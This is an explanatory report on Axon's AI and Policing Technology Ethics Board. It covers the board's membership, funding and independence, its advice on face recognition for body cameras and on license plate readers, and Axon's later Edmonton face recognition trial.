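# The Policing Project and Axon's AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board

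## How the board was set up, staffed and paid

Axon Enterprise, of Scottsdale, Arizona, sells weapons, cameras and software to police. Its best-known product is the Taser, which fires barbed probes and uses electricity to make a person's muscles contract. About 94 percent of US policing agencies issue Tasers, according to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023). Axon is also the country's largest maker of police body cameras. The company was called TASER International until 2017. It changed its name as chief executive Rick Smith wanted to shift its focus from stun guns to cameras, data storage and software, according to MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*. In February 2017 it bought two video-analysis firms to apply artificial intelligence (AI) to the data that police departments collect.

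The Policing Project is a non-profit center at New York University School of Law. Barry Friedman, a law professor there, founded it in 2015 (Policing Project, 2020). Most calls for police accountability concern what its staff call the "back end", meaning misconduct investigations, prosecutions and court rulings, which all start after something has gone wrong. The Policing Project works on the "front end", where the public gets a say in the rules before police act under them (Policing Project, 2024). A board that advises on products before they go on sale fits that approach well. Friedman was a member of Axon's board from the start.

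Axon announced its AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board on 26 April 2018, the day the members first met. In the announcement, Axon (2018) said the Board would meet twice a year and give expert guidance, with particular attention to AI's effect on communities. Smith said Axon's AI work aimed to free officers from data entry. But *Advocates urge Axon to abandon facial recognition consideration*, a news item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Smith had also said face recognition was "under active consideration", and that prospect worried outsiders.

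The Board could advise Axon but had no power to approve or block a product. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says the members' purpose was to guide and advise the company on new AI-powered policing technologies, "not to formally approve particular products", and the *Second Report* (2019) repeats those words. Jeremy Gillula, one of the first members, told MuckRock that, as far as Gillula knew, the Board could not force anyone at Axon to do anything, and that its power was "the ability to speak". The rules on secrecy and publication therefore matter more than they would for a board with a veto.

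### The members

The board began with eight members. Axon (2019) announced three more in March 2019, bringing the board to the eleven members behind the first report that June. Another three joined in March 2020, increasing the representation of women and minorities, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* lists five more who joined in 2020 and early 2021. The posts below are the ones members held when they joined, except for the last two people, whose posts date from January 2023.

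| Joined | Members |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | Ali Farhadi (computer scientist, University of Washington); Barry Friedman (Policing Project); Jeremy Gillula (privacy and civil liberties technologist); Jim Bueermann (president, Police Foundation); Miles Brundage (research fellow, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford); Tracy Ann Kosa (fellow, Stanford University); Vera Bumpers (chief, Houston Metro Police); Walt McNeil (sheriff, Leon County, Florida) |
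| March 2019 | Mecole Jordan (director, United Congress of Community and Religious Organizations); Christy Lopez (Georgetown University Law Center); Kathleen O'Toole (former head of the Seattle and Boston police) |
| March 2020 | Wael Abd-Almageed (engineering researcher, University of Southern California); Danielle Citron (law professor, University of Virginia); Chris Harris (criminal justice director, Texas Appleseed) |
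| 2020 | Carmen Best (former Seattle police chief) |
| Early 2021 | Charlie Beck (former Los Angeles police chief); Rebekah Delsol (Open Society Justice Initiative); Giles Herdale (Royal United Services Institute, London); Warren Stanley (former head, California Highway Patrol) |
| By June 2022 | Ryan Calo (law professor, University of Washington); Jennifer Lynch (surveillance litigation director, Electronic Frontier Foundation) |

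Four of the eleven members in June 2019 came from policing, including Bueermann, whose Police Foundation is a research body. The others came mainly from law, computing and privacy. The members said that "at least one" of them came from the communities that police technology affects. They acknowledged that the Board was less diverse than it should be and mostly American, although Axon sells abroad. Two of the members recruited in 2021 were from the United Kingdom, which made the Board a little more international.

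Board turnover was high. The table lists 21 names, but only 12 members remained to vote in 2022 on Axon's plan for Taser-equipped drones, so at least nine had left by then. Nine of the remaining 12 resigned within weeks of the vote.

### The civil rights groups' letter

On the day of the first meeting, a coalition of civil rights and civil liberties groups published an open letter to the Board. The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) counted itself and 41 others as signatories. They included the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP, the Algorithmic Justice League and another New York University center, the AI Now Institute. The full text, as published by EFF (2018), contains four demands:

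1. The Board should treat certain products as unethical whatever the safeguards, above all real-time face recognition on live body-camera video. The signatories argued that it would deter people from speaking and gathering, especially at protests, that it would misidentify innocent people at rates that differ by race and gender, and that it could prime officers to see danger and use more force than they need.
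2. The Board should put people from heavily policed communities at the center of its deliberations, including survivors of mass incarceration and of police violence. Without them, the signatories wrote, the process "will have no legitimacy".
3. Axon should do everything it can to limit unethical use by its customers. The signatories suggested contract terms that ban such use, a right to withdraw products from agencies that break the terms, and a refusal to sell some features to agencies without enforceable safeguards. Where Axon could not limit misuse, the Board should advise against the product.
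4. The Board should review all of Axon's digital products, including its evidence database and Axon Citizen, a service through which the public sends tips and evidence to police.

The letter's signatories described the members as well respected and said they looked forward to working with them, and they did not call for a boycott. Fortune (2018) nonetheless reported that the Board's founding was already meeting "backlash and controversy". Axon had invited people from the same civil liberties and racial justice circles as the signatories, but most declined. The Axon AI Ethics Board explained that some were reluctant to sign non-disclosure agreements, and also pointed to the concern in the letter about the Board's composition and working principles. This explanation comes from the people who joined, and those who declined may have had other reasons. Two people from EFF did join. Gillula, its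 technology policy director at the time, joined in a personal capacity and took no part in the letter, and Lynch was a member by 2022.

The Board's conciliatory reply came fourteen months later. Members said that they understood the concerns, regretted the refusals and had worked to recruit a wider range of people, but they defended the non-disclosure agreements. They pressed the third demand hard. Axon had at first said it could not dictate its customers' policies or patrol misuse. Members answered that it already controlled some aspects of how police use its products and should build in limits and audit trails. They turned down the fourth demand in practice, because they had neither the time nor the expertise to vet everything Axon sells. For instance, they got a short briefing on a new Taser and two new camera systems but did not deliberate on any of them. On the second demand, "at least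 one" member from affected communities falls far short of putting those communities at the center. The Board's first real test concerned the first demand.

### What Axon promised

At the first meeting the members drew up operating principles, which take the form of commitments from Axon to the Board. There are six:

1. When Axon considers a new AI application or police technology that may carry substantial ethical risks, it will give the Board a chance to discuss the pros and cons and the most ethical way to proceed. It will hold that discussion before launch.
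2. Axon will tell the Board which tools it has built to let others oversee how police use its main AI technologies, and it will build such tools.
3. Axon will explain the logic of its algorithms: what each model is for, how someone might misuse it, and what Axon has done to prevent that.
4. Axon will describe the data on which it trains a model, show that it has considered possible bias in the data, and explain what it has done about any harm from bias or error.
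5. Axon will list every input that an algorithm uses when it runs, with a description of each.
6. Axon will tell the Board how it keeps data secure and private.

Five of the six are mostly about information. Only the first concerns the decision to go ahead, and it requires Axon to hold a discussion but not to wait for a recommendation, follow it or explain a refusal. When this duty applies is also loosely defined, because someone has to judge that a product "may" carry "substantial" ethical risks. That person would ordinarily work for Axon, since the Board cannot ask about a product it has never heard of.

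Axon employees who thought the company was breaking these promises could go to either of two people. Mike Wagers, Axon's own lead for the Board, sat outside the AI team's chain of command and would take concerns to Axon's leadership. The Board would also choose one of its members each year as ombudsperson (someone who hears complaints from outside the management line). The first ombudsperson, Tracy Ann Kosa, had met with employees by June 2019. Staff could speak to the Board without fear that their names would be revealed. The ombudsperson was probably the more useful of the two, since Wagers was also the company's main liaison with the Board and helped run its meetings, which made it awkward for him to receive complaints about how Axon treated the Board. In 2019 members still expected the channels to be most useful later, once Axon had turned the Board's advice into internal rules and employees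 could report violations of them.

### The Policing Project as staff

At the early meetings, Axon took its duty to inform the Board so seriously that its presentations filled much of the two days, leaving members little time to talk among themselves or study what they had heard. Some doubted they were making progress. Partly in response, Axon asked the Policing Project to staff the Board, believing this would give the Board more independence, direction and efficiency. The other members were told of the decision and invited to object, but none did.

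From then on the center's staff, chiefly Farhang Heydari, scheduled the meetings, drafted the agendas, ran the discussions and prepared substantive material. Where they could, they also reviewed Axon's presentations beforehand and suggested changes. The Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board* also lists research and drafting the Board's reports among the staff's tasks. Most of what the public knows of the Board's reasoning therefore comes from text the center drafted, although all eleven members in 2019 agreed to the contents of the first report.

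According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* page, Friedman served "as an original member" from 2019 to 2022, but Axon's April 2018 announcement already lists Friedman among the first eight members. The page covers Friedman's membership and the center's staff work in one sentence, so 2019 may be when the staff work began.

### How independent it was

The ALI Adviser's *As Axon Eyes Entry into ALPR Market* (ALPRs are license plate readers) describes the Board as operating "independently from the company". The Board was more independent in some parts of the arrangement than in others.

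Axon picked the first members after consulting some of them. Those members suggested later recruits, whom the sitting members ratified and Axon appointed. This gave the Board real influence over its own growth, though Axon's first choices also shaped the later ones. Members saw the danger of a self-perpetuating board and discussed a more orderly way of nominating people in April 2019, but they had not settled on a procedure by June.

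The Board gained more control of its agenda once the Policing Project took it over, and members could also raise matters Axon had not asked about. At their suggestion, Axon arranged a full day of implicit bias training for its AI developers in May 2019. Smith still regularly attended meetings and joined in the discussion, as did the head of AI and other staff, and Axon employees also sat on the face recognition subcommittee. This was useful because engineers could answer questions on the spot, but it also meant that members were often judging products in front of the people who would build them.

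In June 2019, members said Axon had never failed to provide information they asked for, and they called the company "fastidious" about the operating principles. In one notable case they learned of a product's development only shortly before the meeting that was to discuss it, but they attributed this to the scramble of a new body rather than bad intent. Axon then did better with its license plate reader, which it raised with the Board in May or June 2019 and announced that October. But members had no way under the arrangement to check whether they were hearing about everything, and the promise to consult them depended on Axon's goodwill. Friedman and colleagues recount that in 2022 the company told the Board of its plan for Taser drones in schools only shortly before going public, which members considered a breach.

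The non-disclosure agreements covered only trade secrets and products still in development. Members could discuss a technology once Axon had made it public, and they could speak about Axon's operations or policing technology in general at any time. They did not need permission to talk to journalists. When members wanted to share something the agreements arguably covered, Axon agreed in every case they knew of.

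If Axon dropped a technology before production, however, the Board had to keep the information confidential for good. Outsiders were therefore least likely to hear about cases where the Board had persuaded Axon to abandon a bad idea early, which is about the best result an ethics board can hope for. Members wrote in 2019 that their deliberations appeared to have changed which products Axon develops, but readers had to take much of that on trust. The agreements also outlasted the Board. When the nine who had resigned published their account of the drone proposal in January 2023, they used only product information that Axon had already released in press statements, executives' remarks and patent filings. They could give so much detail because Axon had chosen to announce the drones.

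Axon promised in 2018 to publish one or two reports a year on the Board's work. Instead, the members published their own when they thought they had something worth saying, and they used the first to tell Axon to respond in public. They produced three, in June 2019, October 2019 and February 2021, fewer than Axon had promised over four years. Publication could follow the company's schedule, as when the second report came out on the day Axon announced its plate reader. Still, few corporate advisory bodies publish critical reports on a company's unreleased products, as the Board did.

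Axon paid members' travel costs and offered each of them $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of the two full meetings, or up to $15,000 a year in total. If all eleven members in 2019 had taken the full amount, Axon would have paid $165,000 in fees. Some members declined the meeting fee, some gave it to charity and some kept it. They had not asked one another and did not know what everyone had done, so outsiders cannot tell which members were being paid when the board made a given recommendation. The members defended the fees as fair pay for time-consuming work. A tenured professor or serving police chief does not rely on $15,000 a year for a living, and it seems unlikely that the money bought anyone's vote. A rule requiring members to disclose what they accepted would have settled the matter easily.

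By June 2019 the Policing Project had received $20,000 from Axon toward the cost of staffing the Board and preparing the first report. This met only some of its expenses, so the center covered the rest from other sources. Friedman was both a member of the Board and the head of the organization that Axon was paying to run it. People also moved between Axon, the Board and the Policing Project. Axon hired Regina Holloway, a senior program manager at the Policing Project, as its first vice president of community impact. By January 2023 the Policing Project's advocacy director was Mecole McBride, who seems to be the same person as Mecole Jordan, appointed to the Board in 2019.

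It is unclear how much Axon paid the center after June 2019. Axon agreed to fund a social scientist's review of research on whether Tasers increase police use of force, which board members had wanted for their work on the drones. The Nation reported that a coalition of New York University law students found Axon and other police technology companies among the Policing Project's partners and funders, accused the project of working to "sanitize and legitimize" surveillance and weaponry, and demanded that it refuse such money. The center states on its *Our Partners & Funders* page that it accepts funding from across the political spectrum and promises funders nothing about its results or positions. It acted consistently with that policy in June 2022, giving up the staffing role when the nine members resigned.

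## Face recognition on body cameras

The Board spent more time on face recognition in its first year than on any other technology. It was also the first technology on which members were ready to take a public position, which they did in the June 2019 report. Face recognition covers three technologies, and the Board objected only to face matching, which compares a face with a database to identify the person. Face detection finds the faces in an image without identifying anyone, and face re-identification finds a detected face wherever it reappears in the same video.

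Axon was developing detection and re-identification mainly for redaction, the blurring of faces and other private details before a police department releases footage. The Axon AI Ethics Board strongly supported this work. Body cameras do little for transparency if the public never sees the recordings, and a department that finds redaction too expensive has a reason to withhold them. According to Axon (2019), agencies took up to eight hours to redact each hour of video because staff had to draw boxes around objects by hand, frame by frame. The company's Redaction Assistant, launched in April 2019, draws a box around each face, license plate or screen, and a person then confirms whether to hide it. The City of Kent's law department, an early user, reported that its redaction workload fell by 81 percent in three weeks. That figure comes from a single customer in a press release, but the tool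 plausibly saves a lot of time. Axon still sells it and announced a new version in *Faster, smarter redaction* (2024).

In a footnote, board members cautioned that Axon's engineers would keep what they learned from this work and could adapt it to other uses. Some of the skills also apply to face recognition, since software has to find a face before it can match one.

### The driver without a license

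The members considered face matching one use case at a time, with a method they called the product evaluation framework. It has four steps:

1. Describe the use case, without settling every detail of the design.
2. Assess the benefits. What problem would the product solve, how big is the problem, and how certain is it that the product would help?
3. Assess the social costs, including misuse, loss of privacy, racial bias, more arrests for minor offenses and gradual spread to other uses.
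4. Look for design features that increase the benefits and reduce the costs, then go back over the earlier steps if necessary.

The members did not intend the framework to calculate an answer, and they doubted that anyone could build a tool that would do so for decisions that depend so heavily on values. A proposal can fail at the second step if nobody can name a meaningful benefit, and some of the members' discussions ended at that step.

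The Board tried the framework on three uses it expected to be among the less controversial. In one, an officer stops a driver who has forgotten their license and uses the body camera to check the driver's face against a database. Police would then not have to take the driver to the station just to confirm who they are. Members thought this could be valuable but did not know how often the situation arises. Those with police backgrounds asked around and heard that it might be fairly common. Without data on how common it is or a comparison with how officers handle the problem now, the Board could not tell whether the benefit justified building anything.

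The harms were also harder to assess than they first seemed. Officers could be limited to scanning drivers who agree to it, but a driver who has just been pulled over may not feel free to refuse. Police also ask some people for consent more often than others. The members cited an analysis by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues of 18 million traffic stops in North Carolina, which found that officers were twice as likely to carry out consent searches on black men as on white men. A camera that can identify a driver without a license can also identify a passenger or someone at a protest just as easily, a risk the members called mission creep.

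Members cited the choice of database to search as an example of a question of principle on which reasonable people can disagree. Some people favor mugshots because a smaller database makes the tool less powerful. Others object that mugshots reflect unfair patterns of past arrests, and would rather spread the burden evenly by using driver's license photos. In this use case, mugshots would hardly work because they would identify only drivers whom police had arrested before.

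Board members preferred a camera that checks a face once and keeps no image, which they compared to Snapchat, the app known for disappearing photos. Batteries in 2019 could not power continuous scanning through a whole shift, so an officer would have to start each scan. Axon could require the officer to state a reason aloud or get a supervisor's approval at that point. But better batteries would remove the need to start each scan by hand, and the safeguard would then depend on Axon choosing to keep it.

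The other two uses were finding missing people whose families had added them to a database, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. Board members found the missing persons use the most compelling, though they questioned whether police should hold the database. The wanted list worried them more. A list meant for a few violent offenders could do a lot of damage if police extended it to everyone with a warrant. Most open warrants in the United States are for minor offenses, and in Ferguson, Missouri, African Americans were the targets of 92 percent of the arrest warrants that the city's court issued in 2013. The Board did not simply approve or reject any of the three uses.

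### The six conclusions

The Board concluded from these discussions that companies should start from evidence that a product would bring real benefits, and that they should weigh its benefits and drawbacks in light of how policing and the equipment actually work. The other four of its six general conclusions set conditions on the technology and its buyers.

The Board's best-known conclusion is that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. Members considered the 99 percent accuracy that vendors often advertised meaningless without the conditions of the test. Results depend on the distance, angle and lighting of the face, on whether the camera is moving, and on the computer running the software. Most of these conditions are poor for a body camera on a moving officer, and members understood that the technology produced many false positives and false negatives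 there. It also made more errors on people of color, women and young people. The Board called these disparities "a complete non-starter", because policing already treats racial groups unequally and the tool would make this worse. One cause was that developers had trained their software on unrepresentative sets of faces, so members asked Axon to work on the problem with independent researchers.

Members also wanted companies to report false positives and false negatives separately. An overall accuracy figure can hide how often a system flags innocent people. Suppose a camera scans 1,000 people, one of whom is on a wanted list, and wrongly matches 1 percent of the rest. It will flag about ten innocent people and, at best, one wanted person, even though it handles about 99 percent of the faces correctly. Developers can reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance, but the system will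 then miss more of the people it is looking for. The right balance depends on the use. In a search for a missing person with dementia, a false match may delay a stranger by a few minutes, so accepting more false matches can make sense. With a wanted list, a false match may lead an officer to approach an innocent person expecting violence.

The Board would not endorse any face recognition tool that customers could fully customize. Members argued that there are too many police agencies, and too long a history of agencies using new technology irresponsibly, to allow this. They wanted Axon to set the permitted uses at the time of sale and to prevent customers from installing a less accurate or more biased algorithm.

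Board members held that no jurisdiction should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process. They did not insist on a public vote, but institutions other than the police had to take part. They considered courts alone inadequate because courts respond slowly to new technology and cannot write detailed rules for it. Members also thought that warrants could not regulate mass surveillance, and they called on governments to legislate.

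### What Axon promised, and what it cost

The members asked Axon to commit not to develop any face matching products, either for body cameras or for Axon Evidence, its online system for storing police footage and other evidence. Smith responded on the day the report came out, promising that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019).

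This was much less than the Board had requested. Axon gave up selling the technology but not developing it. Its promise covered cameras but not Axon Evidence, where police could in principle run the same kind of software on recorded video. The Board had also set conditions for reconsidering the question, namely far greater accuracy and equal performance across groups, whereas the (phrase) "at this time" let Axon decide when to reconsider. Smith said Axon would work with the Board on reducing bias in algorithms, according to Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It*, but the company did not commit to restricting what customers could do with its products.

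The Policing Project described the outcome more generously, announcing in *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off its products* that Axon had agreed to stop developing face matching and had accepted other recommendations. Axon's later conduct fits the narrower reading. Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the company had continued "controlled, lab-based research" throughout the pause. The Board had asked for research on bias, so some of this work may have been what members wanted, but outsiders cannot tell how much because Axon has not published it.

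Axon probably gave up little by making the promise in 2019. It had told the Board that no staff were building face matching into a product at the time. Smith had said in April 2018 that the idea was under active consideration, but by August he was telling investors that the technology was not accurate enough to guide police decisions, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. The law was also becoming less favorable to such a product. In May 2019, San Francisco had banned city agencies from using face recognition, and California's legislature was considering a ban on it in police body cameras.

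Axon gave up some possible income. NPR's *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018) pointed out that real-time face recognition could help the company sell its software subscriptions, which bring in money every year. Smith recalled in 2025 that police agencies had wanted the feature. A public promise is also harder to drop quietly than a private judgment that the technology is not ready, and Axon's promise lasted more than six years.

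It may also have influenced other companies, although the evidence is weak. In November 2019, in a case study by MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2019), an Axon representative encouraged other camera makers to consider the same step. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, told the Associated Press in December 2025 that it could add face recognition to body cameras but had chosen not to use it for "proactive identification" (*AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*). Motorola attributed this choice to its own ethical principles and did not rule out changing it.

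### Would better accuracy settle it?

The civil rights coalition that wrote to the Board in 2018 held that no safeguard could make real-time face recognition on body cameras acceptable, so better software would not answer its objection. Other groups took the same position after Axon's announcement. Privacy International (2019) argued that, "accurate or not", the technology would turn a tool for holding police to account into one for mass surveillance. On this view, greater accuracy can make matters worse, because a system that recognizes everyone correctly is better at tracking everyone.

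The Board agreed with part of this. Members wrote that even accurate and fair face recognition would make it far easier for governments to follow people's lives, including which doctors they visit and which meetings they attend. But they left open whether its use on body cameras could ever be justified, and emphasized reliability. This made the recommendation easier for Axon to accept, because Smith already doubted the technology's accuracy and the company did not have to concede that the whole idea was wrong. But it also meant Axon could later cite better accuracy as a reason to start again, even though members had treated accuracy as only one of several conditions.

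### The Edmonton trial

Axon resumed its work on face recognition in Canada. On 2 December 2025, the company and the Edmonton Police Service announced that about 50 officers would test the technology on their body cameras until the end of the month, during daylight only. The software compared faces with one list of 6,341 people whom police had flagged under headings such as "violent or assaultive", "armed and dangerous" and "escape risk", and a second list of another 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant.

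The Western Standard reported that the cameras ran in "Silent Mode", so officers on patrol did not learn of any matches. Trained staff reviewed the matches later. Edmonton police said the system was meant to operate only when officers had begun an investigation or were answering a call, not as they walked through a crowd. They hoped alerts could eventually warn officers that a dangerous person was nearby.

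Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. He justified it by saying that the software had become much more accurate, that rules for oversight were clearer, and that police around the world were already using face recognition. Edmonton's police had experience with the technology and, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition* page, use software from another company, NEC, in criminal investigations. Smith also cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 78 percent of US adults thought face recognition could help find missing people and 74 percent thought it could help solve crimes faster. Neither result shows that people want it on body cameras.

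Several of Smith's commitments follow the Board's 2019 advice. Axon would tune the system to avoid false matches, even if that meant missing some people on the list. A human would review every match, and the system would immediately discard faces that did not resemble anyone listed. Smith also promised stricter standards as the technology moved closer to real-time use, and said Axon was drawing on its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, the Board's successor.

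On other points, the trial fell short of what the Board had asked for. Members wanted equal performance across racial groups before any deployment, but Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. They also wanted Axon to limit how customers use the tool, but each agency would draw up its own list of people to look for. Edmonton's list of people with flags was nearly nine times as long as its list of people with serious warrants, far from the "small subset" in the Board's example of a wanted list.

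Friedman, who had chaired the Board before it broke up, made similar objections. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and show that the technology had improved since 2019, and said police should not use it without a clear indication of its benefits. Friedman did not object to a pilot itself, but saw none of the transparency or accountability that should come with one. Friedman said the decision was not for police agencies alone to make, "and certainly not" for vendors.

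Silent Mode protected the public because officers never saw the results, so a false match could not send them after the wrong person. The police could count false matches, but they could not find out whether alerts would make officers safer or make them quicker to use force. The trial therefore could not show that the technology brings "real benefits to community safety", which was how Smith had defined success.

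### The dispute with the privacy commissioner

Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial. The police said they had to submit an assessment but did not need McLeod's approval to begin. McLeod disagreed, saying "There is no exception in the act for pilots," as quoted in Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The trial could easily finish before the review did. The review was still going on in mid-April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026).

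The Edmonton Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the force, had reviewed the project in September 2025 and raised no objection, on the grounds that it was only a test to collect data. This gave the trial some civilian oversight, but the review took place more than two months before the public heard of the trial, so it was hardly the open process that the Board had called for. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, which the commission's chair, Ben Henderson, disputed. Robertson called it "likely the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" they had observed in Canada, in a comment that the Citizen Lab republished in *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

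Axon does not make its own face recognition model, and in December it declined to name the supplier. CBC News's *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information* (2026), published on 13 April, identified it as Corsight AI, an Israeli company whose technology has reportedly been used for mass surveillance in Gaza. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that police in Essex, England, temporarily stopped using Corsight's software after an initial assessment warned of possible demographic bias. The British Standards Institution also tested Corsight's systems at some point and gave the company a mark of trust. Corsight's record is directly relevant to the Board's earlier concern about bias, but the public could not examine it while the trial was running.

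The same documents showed that a "critical fault" had stopped the matching for a week, about a quarter of the planned trial. The police asked for three more weeks in January, though it is unclear whether they got them. In April 2026 Henderson still expected a police report on the trial and said the report would have to come before any further action.

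## License plate readers and the board's work in 2020

The Axon AI Ethics Board's second report covered automated license plate readers (ALPRs). Police had used these for more than twenty years by 2019, when face recognition on body cameras was still mostly hypothetical. The Board described an ALPR as a camera system that works in four steps. A camera films passing vehicles, and software finds each license plate and reads its characters. Most systems then store the plate number with the time and GPS coordinates. Most also compare the plate with a "hot list" of plates that police want to find, and alert an officer to any match. The FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC) supplies a national hot list. States and cities can add their own, which may include cars with unpaid parking tickets.

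The stored scans matter at least as much as the alerts. Most systems record every car they scan, whether or not police are looking for it, so an investigator can later list the cars that were near a crime scene or retrace one car's movements. In 2019 the largest supplier of these records advertised 9 billion scans from private companies and access to another 1.5 billion from police.

Early license plate readers for patrol cars cost nearly $25,000 per vehicle, so most agencies fitted them to only a few cars. Axon planned to build a reader into the next version of Fleet, its dashboard camera, with software that picks out plates from video of three lanes of traffic at once. A department could then afford a reader in every patrol car and would record the movements of far more drivers.

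This plan prompted the second report. A Board subcommittee met several times over the summer of 2019, the full Board discussed the plan in September, and the report came out on 23 October. Farhang Heydari and Emmanuel Mauleon of the center's staff wrote it under the Board's direction, according to the Policing Project (2019).

### Few hits, many records

Board members used the same framework for license plate readers as for face recognition and again found little evidence of benefits. The best evidence concerned stolen cars, where one study found that readers improved detection by 140 percent. Members found little data on how often stored scans help solve crimes, and the few studies of deterrence suggested that readers do not reduce crime overall.

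Members also cited an American Civil Liberties Union analysis of Maryland data. Police there collected over 29 million scans in the first half of 2012, and 0.2 percent of them matched a hot list. Of those matches, 97 percent concerned a suspended or revoked registration or an emissions violation. About 1,700 matches, or one in every 17,000 scans, concerned anything else. Nearly all the records that police keep are about people they had no reason to look for, though license plate readers may still be useful because a scan costs almost nothing and a few of the matches may be very important.

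ALPR records can reveal where people worship or which protests they attend, and board members found evidence that police had used them to investigate activity protected by the First Amendment. Some officers had used the data to stalk or harass people. Security was also often poor. A 2015 investigation found more than 100 ALPR systems exposed online, and a similar one in 2018 found more than 150 cameras whose data anyone could search.

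Alerts can also lead police to stop the wrong person. The software may misread a plate, or the hot list may be out of date. Officers have held innocent people at gunpoint after false alerts. Even a correct alert identifies only the car, not the driver, which is a particular problem for poorer households that share a car.

The Board expected these harms to fall mostly on Black, Latino and low-income drivers. Police send more officers to minority and low-income neighborhoods, and the readers on their patrol cars go with them. In Oakland, California, an EFF study found more scanning in areas with more Black and Latino residents. Adding people with unpaid fines to hot lists does the most harm to those who cannot pay. One vendor had reportedly given police free readers on condition that they add people who owed court fines to their hot lists. Drivers whom police then stopped could pay on the spot,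 with a 25 percent fee for the vendor, or go to jail.

Board members thought license plate readers could make policing fairer if hot lists covered only serious matters, because officers might then make fewer stops on a hunch. The board had found no evidence of this happening.

### The 15 recommendations

Eleven of the recommendations mainly concern how Axon and other vendors design and sell readers. The Board wanted vendors to:

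1. Make it easy for agencies to publish aggregate data on their use of readers, without identifying anyone.
2. Let agencies choose which offenses trigger an alert. In general, hot lists should leave out civil infractions, offenses that police can handle with a citation, and warrants for unpaid fines and fees.
3. Let agencies turn off immigration-related alerts from NCIC.
4. Help agencies check hot lists routinely for errors and keep them up to date.
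5. Find the shortest retention period that meets police needs, working with agencies, and make it the default. This one was for Axon alone.
6. Create audit trails of alerts and of searches of stored data.
7. Encrypt stored data and secure it against outsiders.
8. Keep no right to access or share the data. Police, for their part, should never share it for use by for-profit third parties.
9. Design readers so that agencies share data with one another openly and under formal, lawful agreements.
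10. Never profit from fines and fees that police collect with the help of readers.
11. Provide training materials that explain the default settings and the reasons for them.

The Board did not recommend a specific retention period, because members did not know how far back useful searches go. They noted that several jurisdictions managed with 30 days or less, and that New Hampshire appeared to ban storing any scans that were not evidence. They also wanted each limit to still apply after data was shared, so that scans from a city with a 21-day limit would keep that limit.

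The Board said that the audit trail should, at a minimum, identify the officer who added a plate to a hot list, every real-time match and every search of stored data. Members suggested that vendors could also require a supervisor's approval for such searches. They asked Axon to include an option that requires a warrant, and gave searches of more than seven days of data as an example of when the law might demand one.

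Two recommendations are for police agencies, which should publish a clear policy before using readers and should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for a stop. An officer should first check by eye that the plate matches the hot list. If police want the registered owner rather than the car, the officer should also check that the driver fits the owner's description. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had made a similar argument to the US Supreme Court, according to EPIC's *Axon Ethics Board* (2019).

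Another recommendation, addressed to both police and lawmakers, is that no agency should acquire readers without an open, democratic process and that any jurisdiction that permits readers should regulate them. The Board also wanted the law to require regular audits. Members preferred local rules but thought federal legislation was also necessary, because ALPR databases cross state lines and no federal law governed them. The last recommendation calls for impartial research and is not addressed to any one group.

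### Why the Board did not ask Axon to stay out

Four months earlier, the Board had asked Axon not to develop face matching. This time it neither endorsed nor opposed Axon's entry into the plate reader market, and it directed much of its criticism at the whole industry. Members explained that plate readers were already widely used. By one estimate, the share of US police agencies using them rose from 19 to 71 percent between 2007 and 2012. Other companies were already selling software that could turn ordinary cameras into readers, so the technology would probably spread even if Axon stayed out. The Board feared a "race-to-the-bottom" in which vendors competed to offer more powerful surveillance, which one company could not stop. But if Axon entered the market with strong controls, communities might demand the same from its competitors.

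This is a reasonable argument, but almost any company can say that its competitors will sell a product if it does not. Board members thought Axon's cheap reader could "increase dramatically" the use of ALPRs by police. They also called the evidence of benefits "remarkably lacking", and under their own framework a product without concrete benefits should go no further. They seem to have let this one proceed because some benefits, such as finding stolen cars, were probably real. EFF called the report "damning" and said it confirmed what critics of ALPRs had argued for years.

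### What Axon built

Axon had told the Board it could build many of the controls, including a public website for each agency's policies and statistics, alerts that agencies could filter by offense, and a tool to show whether scans were concentrated in particular neighborhoods. In 2020 the Board updated its advice as Axon developed the product, Fleet 3. The Policing Project said that Axon agreed to adopt "nearly all" of the recommendations after a series of meetings, but its announcement did not name the exceptions.

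Eight agencies began testing Fleet 3 in March 2021, Police Magazine reported. Axon advertised the system as "disruptively affordable," with a price that would let agencies install it across their entire fleets, as the Board had predicted. Police in Austin, Texas, had over 200 of Axon's vehicle-mounted readers in September 2024 and nearly 500 by April 2025, according to a city audit. They also had 40 fixed cameras from another company, Flock Safety.

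Axon said that Fleet 3 incorporated safeguards from the Board's report, but that claim does not identify them. The system has a retention setting, which agencies can use to comply with a legal limit such as 60 days. It is unclear whether Axon set a short default, as the Board wanted, or how many of the other controls reached customers. Fleet 3 can also stream live video and show where each police vehicle is, according to the product description *Axon Fleet 3*. The Board had warned in 2019 that vendors could easily add new capabilities to readers once police had them.

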